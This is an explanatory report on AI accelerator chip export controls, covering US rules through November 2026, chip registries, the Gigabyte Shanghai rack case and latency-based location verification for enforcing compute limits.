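# Tracking AI accelerator chips and proportionate enforcement of compute controls

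## Which chips are controlled, who handles them and who enforces the rules

An AI accelerator is a processor built for the calculations that train and run AI models. The best-known examples are Nvidia's data-centre graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). Firms that develop the most capable AI models need tens or hundreds of thousands of them, and for years demand has exceeded supply. Since 2022 the United States has used this scarcity to slow China's progress in AI through compute controls, which are legal limits on who may buy, hold, move or remotely use large amounts of AI computing hardware. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, issues and enforces the rules.

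Such limits have little effect unless someone knows where the chips are and who uses them. To track this, firms and regulators record each chip, check the records against a physical count, and look for an explanation when the two disagree. The next step can range from a letter requesting documents to criminal charges, depending on how good the evidence is and how much damage a mistaken response would do.

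### From chip to rack

Training and running a neural network consist mostly of multiplying pairs of numbers and adding the results to running totals. An accelerator has thousands of small units that do this at the same time. Nvidia sells as a single chip a package that contains one or two large pieces of silicon beside stacks of very fast memory. The H100, which Nvidia launched in 2022, has one large piece of silicon, and the B200, from the later Blackwell generation, has two.

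Hardly anyone uses an AI accelerator chip alone. The common unit is a server holding eight GPUs with fast links between them, which for the H100 draws about 10 kilowatts at full load. With Blackwell, Nvidia also began to sell a liquid-cooled rack of 72 GPUs that work as one machine and draw roughly 120 kilowatts. This packaging makes the chips harder to count. Under the law, computing power is added up chip by chip, but a visitor to a data centre sees servers and racks, and a server can look complete from the front after a technician has removed a GPU board.

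Governments can regulate these chips because so few firms make them. Nvidia designs most of them, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures nearly all the leading ones, and three companies (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) supply almost all the specialised memory. Rules that bind these firms therefore cover most of the market outside China. Large purchases are also hard to hide. An H100 has typically sold for $25,000 to $40,000 and a 72-GPU rack for around $3 million, so buying many of them creates invoices and loan records. Running 10,000 H100s takes well over 10 megawatts, enough for grid operators to notice. Small quantities are harder to detect, because a GPU board fits in a suitcase and a few hundred of them use no more power than a modest factory.

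### Where the seller loses sight of the chip

Nvidia designs the B200 chip in California. TSMC, a foundry (a manufacturer that makes chips to other companies' designs), produces the silicon in Taiwan. TSMC or a specialist packaging firm then joins the silicon to the chip's memory, and a server maker such as Foxconn, Dell or Supermicro builds the packaged chip into a server. One or more distributors may buy and resell the server before a data-centre operator installs it. The operator then rents computing time to cloud customers, who use the chip over a network without ever possessing it, an arrangement called remote access.

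Nvidia knows which server maker it sold a chip to. After that it depends on what its customers tell it, and they depend on what their own customers tell them. Jensen Huang, who resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in November 2026 but was back in the post by the end of that month, used this point to defend himself before a US Senate committee on 3 December. He argued that nobody could hold him accountable for the companies his customers sold to, according to Chris McGuire's *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2026). McGuire, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, is unpersuaded and sees at least a massive compliance failure. But Nvidia does have limited knowledge of later sales. Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, is under scrutiny over possible diversion (the movement of a controlled chip to a place, owner or use that the law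 or licence does not allow). It reportedly kept receiving chips from other Nvidia customers after Nvidia had put it on an internal "do not sell" list.

Another gap, McGuire points out, is that US export controls do not prohibit selling AI chips to Chinese firms within the United States. Companies can therefore sell without a licence to Aivres, the US affiliate of Inspur, a Chinese server maker on the Entity List (the US list of organisations to which controlled goods may go only under licence). Export law starts to apply when a server leaves the country, and by then there may have been two sales between Nvidia and whoever holds it.

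Rental is even harder to detect from outside. The chip stays with its declared owner at its declared location, while a company that could not lawfully have bought it uses it remotely. Even a perfect record of chip locations would not reveal this.

### Two reasons to keep track

Export control is the purpose of chip tracking that has laws behind it today. It requires checking only whether an exported chip is where the licence allows and whether the declared customer is using it. Even partial records help, because each smuggling case that officials catch makes the next one more expensive. Congress has considered going further with the Chip Security Act, a 2025 bill on location checks.

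The other purpose is to verify possible limits on AI development. If several governments agreed to cap the size of training runs, or the computing power any one developer may hold, each would want evidence that the others were complying. A large training run occupies thousands of accelerators for weeks, so an account of the chips would be an obvious part of that evidence. This is much more demanding than export control, because the account would have to cover chips that never crossed a border, including those that Huawei and other Chinese firms make for their own market. It would also have to be nearly complete, because an account that omits one chip in ten would do little to reassure a government worried about a secret project. Methods good enough for export control may fall well short of this, so it helps to judge them against each standard separately.

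### How US law measures a chip

The US rules need a single number for computing power, and since October 2023 that number has been total processing performance (TPP). The formula is

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

where MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate in trillions of multiply-and-add steps per second, and bit length is the number of binary digits in each number it handles. The factor of two is there because each step is two operations. Where a chip can work at several bit lengths, the highest result counts.

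Nvidia rates the H100 at about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, not counting the speed-up from a shortcut called sparsity, which the rules also ignore. That is about 495 trillion multiply-and-add steps per second, so the chip's TPP is 2 × 495 × 16, or about 15,800. The TPP is the same for 8-bit numbers, because the chip runs twice as fast on them but each number is half as long. Regulators can also add up the TPP of many chips to measure a whole data centre.

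### The rules from 2022 to early 2026

BIS released the first of the current controls on 7 October 2022. They required exporters to get a licence to send advanced AI chips, or computers containing them, to China. Whether a chip was covered depended on both its processing power and how fast it could exchange data with other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which had slower links but almost the same processing power, and sold them to China lawfully.

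A year later the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) closed that route. It dropped the link-speed test and controlled chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more, along with weaker chips that have enough performance per unit of silicon area. It also extended the licence requirement to many more countries and began restricting sales to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or "Country Group D:5", wherever the company took delivery. Group D:5 is the set of countries under a US arms embargo. It has more than 20 members, including China, according to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026).

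Companies complained that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had imposed the 2022 controls before consulting on them. BIS replied that a six-month delay would have given Chinese buyers time to acquire chipmaking equipment and stockpile parts for supercomputers. It has continued to issue most of its chip rules as interim final rules, which take effect immediately, and the bureau accepts comments afterwards.

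In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration tried to replace this patchwork with a worldwide system. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, exporters would have needed a licence to send advanced chips to any destination, with exceptions for specific countries and users, according to the law firm King & Spalding. The rule also added a control on the weights (the learned numerical parameters) of certain advanced AI models. Industry and allied governments objected. The Trump administration never enforced the rule, and announced in May 2025 that it would not do so.

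A companion measure from the same week, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), survived and covers the start of the supply chain. It requires foundries and packaging firms to presume that an advanced logic chip is a controlled data-centre chip unless they can establish otherwise. This makes it harder for a front company to order AI chips under an innocent description.

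Dropping the AI Diffusion Rule without formally repealing it left lawyers unsure which earlier provisions still applied. One question was whether the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies needed a licence. On 31 May 2026 BIS confirmed that any buyer whose ultimate parent has its headquarters in China needs one, wherever the buyer is. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reported that Trump officials disputed whether there had ever been a gap. The dispute is awkward for anyone reconstructing where chips went in 2025, because a sale that looks like diversion today may have looked lawful to the seller.

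Meanwhile, the US had partly reopened direct sales to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) took effect on 15 January 2026. It has officials review applications to export Nvidia's H200 and comparable chips to China case by case, instead of presuming refusal as before. To qualify for this review, a chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200, which has the same processing performance as the H100 but more memory, qualifies easily. AMD's MI325X, with a TPP of about 20,900, barely qualifies, and Nvidia's Blackwell chips do not.

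The conditions attached to these sales amount to a small tracking regime. Shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the seller ships to customers in the United States. An independent American laboratory must test chips from every shipment before it leaves, but may test only a sample. The buyer has to screen its own cloud customers, and the applicant must list remote users located in, or with parent companies in, China, Russia, Iran and five other places. The scope is odd, because a Chinese company can have its application for a data centre in Shanghai judged on the merits, while its subsidiary in Malaysia still faces a presumption of refusal.

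### The rule in force since 19 November 2026

The main rule now is the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). It uses "Super Intelligence" throughout where earlier rules used "artificial intelligence", because of an executive order on terminology. Unusually, the Treasury Department and the National Security Council (the president's security staff) drafted it, according to the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). The rule formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule, narrows the ways foundries can overcome the presumption described above, and adds two licence requirements.

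Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the Bureau of Industry and Security sees a higher-than-normal risk of diversion. The requirement also covers re-exports from third countries and transfers within the five. The Commerce Secretary can add countries to the list. The department also threatens governments that tolerate evasion with measures such as import restrictions and a lower status in the US control system.

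This requirement does not apply to firms with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States, so an American cloud company can keep equipping its data centres in Malaysia, but a reporting duty applies. *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) says the American companies file the reports monthly. A closer reading by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), places the duty on whoever exports, re-exports or transfers the chips. The difference matters for tracking because a seller can report what it shipped but often cannot confirm what the recipient installed.

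The other requirement restricts the rental of computing power from overseas data centres in any country. Until November 2026 BIS did not treat renting out computing power as an export. The law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces that position to a January 2009 BIS opinion, which the agency reaffirmed in 2014. Now an exporter needs a licence if it has "knowledge" that the chips will go to a data centre supplying more than 12,000,000 TPP to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or Group D:5. Under US export law, knowledge includes awareness of a high probability, so ignoring obvious signs does not protect a seller.

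In hardware, the threshold comes to the following.

| Hardware | Approximate TPP | Number needed to exceed 12,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| One H100 | 15,800 | about 760 |
| Server with eight H100s | 127,000 | 95 |
| One B200 | 36,000 | about 335 |
| Server with eight B200s | 288,000 | 42 |
| Rack of 72 Blackwell GPUs | 2,900,000 | 5 |

Each chip performs slightly better in the rack because Nvidia runs its GPUs faster there. Five racks fit in a single row of a data hall and draw around 600 kilowatts. For comparison, the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s with a combined TPP of about 32 million. The threshold is a little over a third of that, and a very small part of what leading American developers now use. Because the threshold is fixed in TPP, each faster generation will need fewer chips to reach it.

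An operator cannot avoid the threshold by dividing a cluster among several buildings, because the count covers all "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. A customer could apparently still rent 700 H100s from each of several unconnected operators, although training one large model across those sites would be slow. Morrison Foerster singles out the threshold and the counting method as points industry should comment on before the comment period closes on 19 January 2027.

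The duty also applies after delivery. If a data centre starts serving restricted customers above the threshold years after it bought its hardware, the owner, operator or whoever else makes the transfer must get a licence then. Data centres that were already doing so have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to get one or "face future export restrictions". The Bureau of Industry and Security will review applications case by case. It exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people.

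How the rule applies to past rentals is disputed. Morrison Foerster thinks some of BIS's current claims about the legal status of earlier deployments could be challenged, and the opinions of 2009 and 2014 give operators an obvious defence. The position is clearer for future rentals, where a record of only a chip's location and owner is no longer enough to show whether its use is lawful. That also requires knowing who rents the chip, who owns the renter, and how much computing power all such renters have in total.

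McGuire expects Congress to pass the AI Overwatch Act by the end of 2026. The act would write the restrictions on selling Blackwell chips to China into statute for at least 18 months.

### Other governments with a hand on the chips

Under the foreign direct product rule, BIS claims authority over chips that TSMC makes in Taiwan because American software and equipment are used to make them. Within the United States, BIS agents investigate breaches and the Justice Department prosecutes the criminal ones. Abroad, American officials have a legal claim over the goods but no police powers, so they need the host government's help.

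Several other governments have their own controls. Taiwan licenses exports of strategic technology and added Huawei to its list of restricted buyers in 2025. The Netherlands controls exports of the lithography machines needed to make advanced chips. Since July 2025, Malaysia has required a permit to move high-performance American AI chips out of or through the country. China can stop its companies from importing foreign chips, even ones the United States would license.

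Singapore's ministries responded to the November rule within a day. AsiaOne's *US chip export control* (2026) reports that they do not condone companies using a Singapore connection to get around other countries' export controls. They promised action against those who break Singapore's own laws. Breaching an American licence condition does not automatically break those laws, so prosecutors need an offence under local law, such as a false declaration to a supplier. To prove it, they need documents showing what the buyer said about the chips and where the chips then went.

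## Keeping a record of every chip

An investigator tracing where a chip went has to piece together files from several companies and customs offices. A chip registry would put this information in one place by recording each chip's identity, owner, location and status. Whoever handles the chip would update the record when any of these changes. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) wrote that they knew of no central tracking of the millions of AI chips already in existence. US rules have since added reporting by exporters but have not created a registry.

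### The records that exist today

Nvidia and the server makers give each product a serial number and note which customer they shipped it to. These are the best records of a chip's first months, but they usually stop at the first buyer. A warranty claim can add a later record, because the customer has to send in the failed part, but anyone holding smuggled hardware has good reason to pay an independent repair shop instead.

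Data-centre operators know much more. Their asset databases typically give each server's rack and position, and their management software can read every GPU's serial number from the running machine. But operators keep these databases for maintenance and accounting, rarely show them to outsiders, and can edit them. Where a cloud firm rents its data-centre space, the landlord may know only how much power the firm's racks draw.

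Customs declarations cover the border crossings in between. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) rates analyzing trade data as something governments can do now, and cites work that used it to identify countries through which goods pass to evade controls. A sudden jump in a small country's server imports is worth an official's attention. But tariff codes group AI servers with many other machines, declarations seldom give serial numbers, and a resale within one country produces no declaration. The new exporters' reports also don't cover what happens after the shipment.

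### How Gigabyte traced a rack in Shanghai

On 27 November 2026 Bloomberg reported that a data centre in Shanghai held a rack of 72 Blackwell GPUs, which US rules bar from China. Its reporters had found the serial numbers in Chinese documents. Deccan Chronicle's *Taiwan's Gigabyte Probes Reports About Nvidia Server Found in China* (2026) identifies the rack as a GB300 NVL72 made by Gigabyte, a Taiwanese company that builds Nvidia's chips into servers. Three days after Bloomberg's report, Gigabyte said it had matched the serial numbers to shipments to a Malaysian customer in late 2025, according to AsiaOne's *Taiwan's Gigabyte traces banned Nvidia chips reportedly in China to Malaysian customer* (2026). Gigabyte did not name the customer and did not know how the equipment had reached Shanghai.

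Some of the records exist because someone borrowed against the hardware. A Chinese financing record lists the rack as security for a $14 million loan, according to EconoTimes' *Gigabyte Says Blackwell Racks Were Shipped to Malaysia Under an Export License* (2026). Lenders have their own reasons to record serial numbers, because they want to be able to identify what they can seize.

The match tied one machine to one sale and dated that sale long after the controls began, which rules out the excuse that the goods had left before the rules changed. In an earlier case, Reuters found in April 2024 that Chinese organisations had obtained restricted Nvidia chips through local resellers, in servers made by Gigabyte, Dell and Supermicro. It could not establish whether the resellers had bought the servers before the US tightened its rules in late 2023. A dated record of each sale would have shown when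 they bought them.

It is still unknown who moved the rack or when. The Malaysian customer may have sent it on, sold it to someone who did, or never taken delivery. A Malaysian import declaration and a permit to move the rack out of the country would narrow this down. If officials find the declaration but no permit, the rack probably left Malaysia illegally. The public evidence rests on paperwork, and the borrower could have copied the serial numbers from elsewhere, so somebody should still inspect the rack itself.

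None of this stopped the diversion. Gigabyte had required written assurances against it and had told customers not to rent computing power to Chinese-backed entities. It promised to halt shipments if it found a breach, but about a year had already passed, and it believed it had sent the same customer further small shipments in that time. Neither American officials nor Taiwanese prosecutors had contacted it. TechSpot's *Gigabyte says server with banned Nvidia chips found in Shanghai was shipped* (2026) points out that serial numbers often help only after a diversion has happened. Here they helped because journalists had obtained Chinese documents, which no enforcement agency can count on.

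### What a registry entry would contain

A usable entry needs a serial number, the chip's model (from which a regulator can work out its TPP), its owner, the site and rack where it sits, and its status, such as in transit, in service or destroyed. It should also give the serial number of the server that contains the chip and name the physical holder separately from the owner, who may rent space in another company's building. Renters also matter under the November 2026 rule, but they may change by the hour, so it makes more sense for cloud companies to keep their own rental logs. An investigator can match those logs to the registry by site.

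The table follows an invented chip from factory to scrap.

| Date | Event | Who reports it | What changes in the entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2027 | A packaging firm finishes and tests the chip | Packaging firm | New entry with serial number, model and owner (Nvidia); status "in stock" |
| April 2027 | Nvidia sells it to a server maker | Both companies | Owner and holder |
| May 2027 | The server maker mounts it in an eight-GPU server | Server maker | Server's serial number |
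| June 2027 | A cloud company in Malaysia buys the server | Exporter and buyer | Owner and licence number; status "in transit", then "received" |
| July 2027 | The cloud company installs the server | Cloud company | Site and rack; status "in service" |
| November 2028 | The chip fails and goes back for repair | Cloud company and repairer | Holder; status "under repair"; a spare chip takes its place in the server |
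| January 2029 | The repairer returns it, and it goes into another server | Both companies | Holder, rack and server's serial number; status "in service" |
| May 2031 | The cloud company sells the server to a university | Seller and buyer | Owner, holder, site and rack |
| August 2034 | A recycler shreds the chip | Recycler and a witness | Status "destroyed", with a certificate; the entry stays on file |

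The seller and the buyer should both report each transfer. If the seller reports a sale and the buyer does not confirm receipt within a few weeks, the registrar has reason to investigate long before a journalist finds the chip. Under this rule, Gigabyte's customer would have had to confirm installation at a named address or leave the record visibly incomplete. The customer could still have lied, so a registry also needs inspections and technical proof of location.

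Repairs are probably the easiest step to get wrong. When a technician replaces a failed GPU with a spare, somebody has to update both entries, or the registry will still list the failed chip in the server and the spare in the storeroom. In *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023), published by the Center for a New American Security, a US think tank, Tim Fist and Erich Grunewald estimated that about 5% of Nvidia's A100 chips fail each year under heavy use. At that rate, an operator with 100,000 GPUs replaces about 14 a day, and sloppy record-keeping would soon produce enough innocent errors to hide a theft.

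### Proposals since 2023

Two papers developed the idea of a chip registry in 2023, with different aims. Shavit wanted rival governments to be able to check each other's compliance with limits on AI training. His *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes starting the record at the factory, because fewer than two dozen plants could then make chips advanced enough for efficient AI training. Monitors there could establish how many chips exist, giving a total that the registry's entries should match.

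Shavit relies on a chain of custody, a documented sequence of each chip's holders that starts at the factory. The factory makes many chips on one silicon wafer, and other firms then cut up the wafer and package the pieces. Each firm signs for what it receives, and if anything goes missing, the most recent holder is responsible. When the chip reaches its final owner, its number goes into a directory that all the governments trust. The chain would also have to cover defective pieces, since a factory could otherwise write off good chips as scrap and sell them.

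Fist and Grunewald argued that BIS could not enforce export controls well because it had no reliable way of knowing where chips were supposed to be. Under their plan, BIS would grant most export licences on condition that owners report when they resell, destroy or lose a chip. Inspectors would then check a random sample. They estimated that a pilot would cost less than $1 million and that a full programme with capacity for 30,000 inspections a year would cost $10–12 million annually, about 5% of BIS's 2023 budget.

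Later authors have mostly extended these designs. Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) would start by having makers and resellers report transfers, then give each leading chip a unique identity number, and later add custody records and random audits. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose one registry for what factories produce and sell and another for tracking finished chips. Customs officers would seize undeclared chips, and owners who broke the rules could lose access to updates for the chips' built-in software (firmware). Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) have gone furthest by drafting a treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*.

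| Proposal | What it covers | Who would hold the data |
|---|---|---|
| Shavit | AI training chips, perhaps excluding those that individuals own | International consortium of governments |
| Fist and Grunewald | Controlled chips after export, perhaps excluding purchases of eight or fewer | BIS |
| Belfield | State-of-the-art AI chips | Participating states |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | Chips above a performance threshold still to be set | New international technical body |
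| Scher and colleagues | Groups of chips with more computing power or memory than 16 H100s | Technical body of a coalition led by the US and China |

Scher and Thiergart rate the feasibility of a chip registry as high and expect it to take less than a year. Ansari calls it "near-term", which on his scale means it needs engineering work but no fundamental research. These ratings are believable for the database itself, because even ten million chips with ten updates each would make only 100 million records, which is routine for a bank. Getting truthful entries from thousands of owners in dozens of countries is much harder, and neither rating is much help in estimating how long that would take.

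### Registering the chips that already exist

Scher and colleagues give the most detailed account of how governments could find chips already in use. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US organisation that considers superintelligence an extinction risk. Their proposed treaty would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations, somewhat less than DeepSeek-V3 needed. It would apply to any "covered chip cluster", meaning chips in one place or on a fast network that together exceed 16 H100s in computing power or memory.

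The limit was set at 16 partly because so few chips would need about two years to reach the banned level, and partly because few individuals own that many. It equals a TPP of about 253,000, which even a single server with eight B200s exceeds. The US threshold for renting to Chinese companies is 47 times as high.

Each government would have 120 days from the treaty's entry into force to find its clusters, move them into declared facilities and submit a register. For each cluster, the register would list the location, the type and number of chips, how they are connected, and serial numbers where available. Governments would update it at least every 90 days. They would also give 14 days' notice before moving any AI chips, and the coalition's technical body would have to approve the move. A broken chip would count as a working one until that body certified its destruction, so that owners could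 not report chips as broken and then repair them in secret. Monitoring of new chips would begin with the manufacture of the processor and its memory.

The search for existing chips would start with several years of sales records from chip and server makers, which officials would compare with what owners declare. Satellite images and electricity data would help find sites with more than about 10,000 H100s. For groups of a hundred chips or fewer, the search would rely more on buying chips from their owners, sting operations and watching the black market. Clusters of fewer than 1,000 H100s would generally have to move to shared, monitored buildings, but their owners could keep ownership of the chips and use them over a network.

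The timeline in the draft's appendix is slower than its articles require. Governments would register clusters of 10,000 H100s or more on the first day, those of 1,000 by day 10 and those of 100 by day 100, but those of 16 only in the second year, well past the 120-day deadline. A government could therefore miss the deadline without hiding anything, and its rivals would have difficulty telling delay from concealment.

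Scher and colleagues argue that old chips are worth tracking even though new ones will soon provide most of the world's computing power, because the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips and not on their share of the total. This is right for their purpose, since by their figures 1,000 H100s could reach the banned level in 12 days. The case for tracking old chips is weaker for export controls, which are meant to slow a country down, so a registry that covered only new sales would still be useful there.

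### Choices in the design

Registering whole servers would cut the number of entries by a factor of eight, or 72 for the large racks, but the entry would still be correct if somebody removed the GPUs. Separate entries for each chip, linked to the server's number, avoid this problem and take little extra work, because the operator's software can read all the numbers at once. An inspector can still begin by counting servers.

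How often owners should report depends on what the registry is for. Monthly or quarterly reports may be enough for export controls, since a smuggled chip usually stays where it is useful to its new owner. They are too infrequent for a cap on training. In the 90 days between updates of the draft treaty's register, 1,000 H100s could complete seven training runs at the banned level. The 14-day notice of transfers is meant to close part of this gap, but someone planning a secret training run probably wouldn't give notice.

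A national registry is quicker to set up than an international one because BIS can already attach reporting duties to its licences. It would leave out chips that Huawei and others make and sell within China, and owners abroad might resent sending their inventories to Washington. An international body could address both problems, but only if the United States and China agreed to create it, and Scher and colleagues concede that the political will does not exist today. A national registry is the obvious choice for export controls. If its designers used a common format for entries, a later treaty body could take over the data.

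Either version would contain valuable secrets. With access to it, a competitor could see how fast an AI company is expanding, and thieves or foreign spies would learn where the hardware is. The simplest protection is to let only a few officials see full entries and to publish only totals. The United States and the Soviet Union did something similar under the 1991 START I treaty, exchanging the coordinates of their strategic weapons in a classified side agreement.

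Cryptography offers stronger protection. For records of training runs, Shavit suggests that a company first hand over only a hash, a short code computed from a document. Nobody can feasibly reconstruct the document from the code, but any later edit to the document would change the code. A company could also hash each line of its inventory, adding a random number so that outsiders cannot guess the contents, and reveal only the lines an inspector selects. But officials could then no longer search the registry for a serial number that turns up in Shanghai. An export-control registry exists mainly for such searches, so hashing is better suited to a treaty between rivals.

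### False entries and missing chips

A registry is only as reliable as the link between each entry and a physical chip, and labels are easy to copy. In March 2026 US authorities arrested Supermicro's co-founder Yih-Shyan Liaw and two colleagues over an alleged scheme to divert servers to China. BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling* reports that they are accused of faking documents and using dummy equipment to pass audits.

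A number inside the chip is harder to fake. Nvidia builds a secret key into each H100 during manufacture, and the chip can use it to answer a random challenge in a way that other devices cannot, so an inspector who runs this test does not have to trust the label. However, anyone who extracted the key could make another device pass for the chip, and Scher and Thiergart suspect that current chips would not withstand an attack by a capable state. Ansari mentions another method, which derives the chip's identity from tiny random variations in its silicon, but notes that it needs more research.

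Each resale adds a firm that may keep poor records or disappear. Making the last recorded holder responsible for a chip gives each firm a reason to report selling it, but this does not work against a shell company that closes after one deal. A stricter rule would keep the seller responsible until the buyer has confirmed receipt and installation. Fist and Grunewald also suggest that sales contracts require customers to get any BIS licence they need before reselling.

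Exemptions for small owners save a lot of paperwork but encourage buyers to split their purchases. If buyers of eight or fewer chips did not have to register, 95 front companies could each buy one server with eight H100s and together reach the computing power at which the November 2026 rule on rentals applies. Recording the first sale even to exempt buyers would let officials look for shared addresses, directors or bank accounts. *The Closing Window* (2026) recommends limiting direct sales to small buyers and steering them towards cloud services. That would keep the hardware in fewer places but would not suit a hospital or laboratory whose data must stay on its own machines.

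The hardest chips to add to a registry are those that have already disappeared. Grunewald and Fist (2025), in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips into China in 2024. Epoch AI, a research group, added up public allegations of diverted or missing chips and reached a total of almost 300,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, though courts have tested few of these claims. People who hold such chips have no reason to register them. An amnesty or a buy-back might bring in some of the chips outside China, and the rest will gradually wear out or become too slow to be worth the electricity.

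Until then, old, unregistered chips can still add to the power of newer machines. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) points out that spreading a training run over many sites is inefficient, so the run needs more chips in total and is harder to hide from a registry that covers most chips. But developers are getting better at combining different kinds of hardware in one run. They could add unregistered chips to registered ones and pass a legal threshold without the regulator noticing.

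## Checking a chip's location from a distance

A chip registry records where a chip is supposed to be. Location verification provides technical evidence that the chip is within a stated area, and officials can collect some of this evidence remotely. The method that has attracted the most interest in Washington measures how long a chip takes to answer a message. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick answer proves that the chip is close to the sender.

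Asher Brass and Onni Aarne set out the idea for AI accelerators in *Location Verification for AI Chips* (2024), published by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a US think tank. They expected such checks to be much less precise than satellite positioning but harder to fake, and precise enough to help enforce export controls. They also suggested combining the checks with a central chip registry, because a chip's measured location is of little use unless someone can compare it with the declared one.

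### From reply time to distance

A check needs a landmark server, which is a trusted computer at a known location, and a chip with its own secret key, such as the one Nvidia builds into each H100. The exchange has five steps:

1. The landmark generates a long random number (the challenge), sends it towards the chip and starts a clock.
2. The server that houses the chip receives the challenge and passes it on, since a GPU normally has no internet connection of its own.
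3. The chip signs the challenge with its secret key.
4. The signature travels back to the landmark, which stops the clock.
5. The landmark checks the signature against the public key on file for that chip.

The challenge has to be new each time, or a smuggler could record an old answer and replay it. The signature prevents another chip from replying instead. Placing a relay computer next to the landmark doesn't help a smuggler either, because the relay doesn't have the chip's key and must forward the challenge to the real chip and wait for its reply.

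During the measured time *t*, the signal travels to the chip and back, which is twice the distance *d*. It cannot have travelled faster than light, whose speed is *c*, so

d ≤ c·t/2

Light travels about 300 km in a millisecond (ms), so if a chip's reply reaches a server 10 ms after the server sent its query, the chip is at most 300 × 10 / 2 = 1,500 km away. Light moves at about two-thirds of that speed in glass fibre, which would lower the limit to 1,000 km. A cautious regulator should still use 1,500 km, because a smuggler could rent a radio or satellite link, which carries signals at nearly the full speed of light.

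Suppose a cloud company declares that a chip is in Kuala Lumpur, about 300 km from a landmark in Singapore. Hainan, China's southern island province, is more than 1,900 km from Singapore. A reply within 12 ms means the chip is at most 1,800 km from the landmark, which rules out Hainan and the Chinese mainland beyond it. A signal would take about 3 ms to travel to Kuala Lumpur and back through a straight fibre, so a chip that is where the company says it is has 9 ms left for detours and processing.

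### More landmarks, and the cost of delay

The reply time to one landmark places the chip within a circle around it. With two landmarks, the chip must lie where their circles overlap. If the landmarks are 1,000 km apart and each gets a reply within 4 ms, the chip is at most 600 km from each, and the overlap is a lens about 200 km wide and 660 km long. A third landmark off to one side can shorten the lens.

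Any delay makes the area larger. If each reply in this example takes 1 ms longer, both limits rise to 750 km and the lens covers more than four times the area. Such delays are normal, because cables follow roads and coastlines, data waits in queues at busy routers, and the chip needs time to sign. *Server Location Verification and Server Location Pinning* (2016), a paper on checking where websites' servers are, cites earlier measurements in which the edge of the network alone added about 5 ms. If all of that delay falls within one round trip, it adds 750 km of uncertainty at light speed.

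This would be tolerable in the Singapore example but not in Taipei. The Chinese city of Fuzhou is only about 250 km from Taipei, and light makes that round trip in 1.7 ms. A landmark in Taipei could rule out Fuzhou only if the chip replied faster than that.

A landmark can reduce the effect of congestion by repeating the test and keeping the fastest reply, since congestion only adds time. It can also subtract the time the chip needs to sign, but only the shortest time anyone could achieve. If it subtracted an average, a smuggler could make the chip look closer than it is by speeding up its signing.

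The website paper also shows how to test a declared address without searching the whole world. Its system chooses three computers that surround the claimed location. Each one times its connection to the target and to the other two, which measures current network delays in the region. The system avoids standard "ping" messages because networks may delay or discard them. A regulator with a registry could use a similar method to check each declared data centre.

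Another approach estimates the chip's most likely position. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes converting each delay into an approximate distance and combining the distances from several landmarks. Katharina Kohls and Claudia Diaz published an optimisation method for this in 2022. An estimate can be much tighter than an upper limit, but it is easier to manipulate because an owner can shift the estimated position by slowing the replies to some landmarks. Slower replies only loosen the upper limits. Estimates are therefore useful for deciding where to look, while upper limits are better evidence that a chip is outside China.

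The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, puts the accuracy at about 20 miles (32 km) at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). Light covers 32 km and back in about 0.2 ms, so this accuracy requires a nearby landmark and almost no unexplained delay. It would usually show which country a chip is in, but would not reliably distinguish between two data centres in the same city.

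Enforcing a treaty on AI training might require confirming which building a chip is in. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) points out that a landmark very close to a chip can measure the distance to it very precisely. A round trip of 10 microseconds, for example, limits the distance to 1.5 km, though today's servers would have trouble passing on and signing a challenge that quickly. The paper proposes adding a secure processor to each accelerator, in a tamper-resistant casing. This processor could contact the landmark anonymously, work out its own distance, and then prove that it was in a permitted area without revealing where, which would suit rival governments that want to keep their sites secret.

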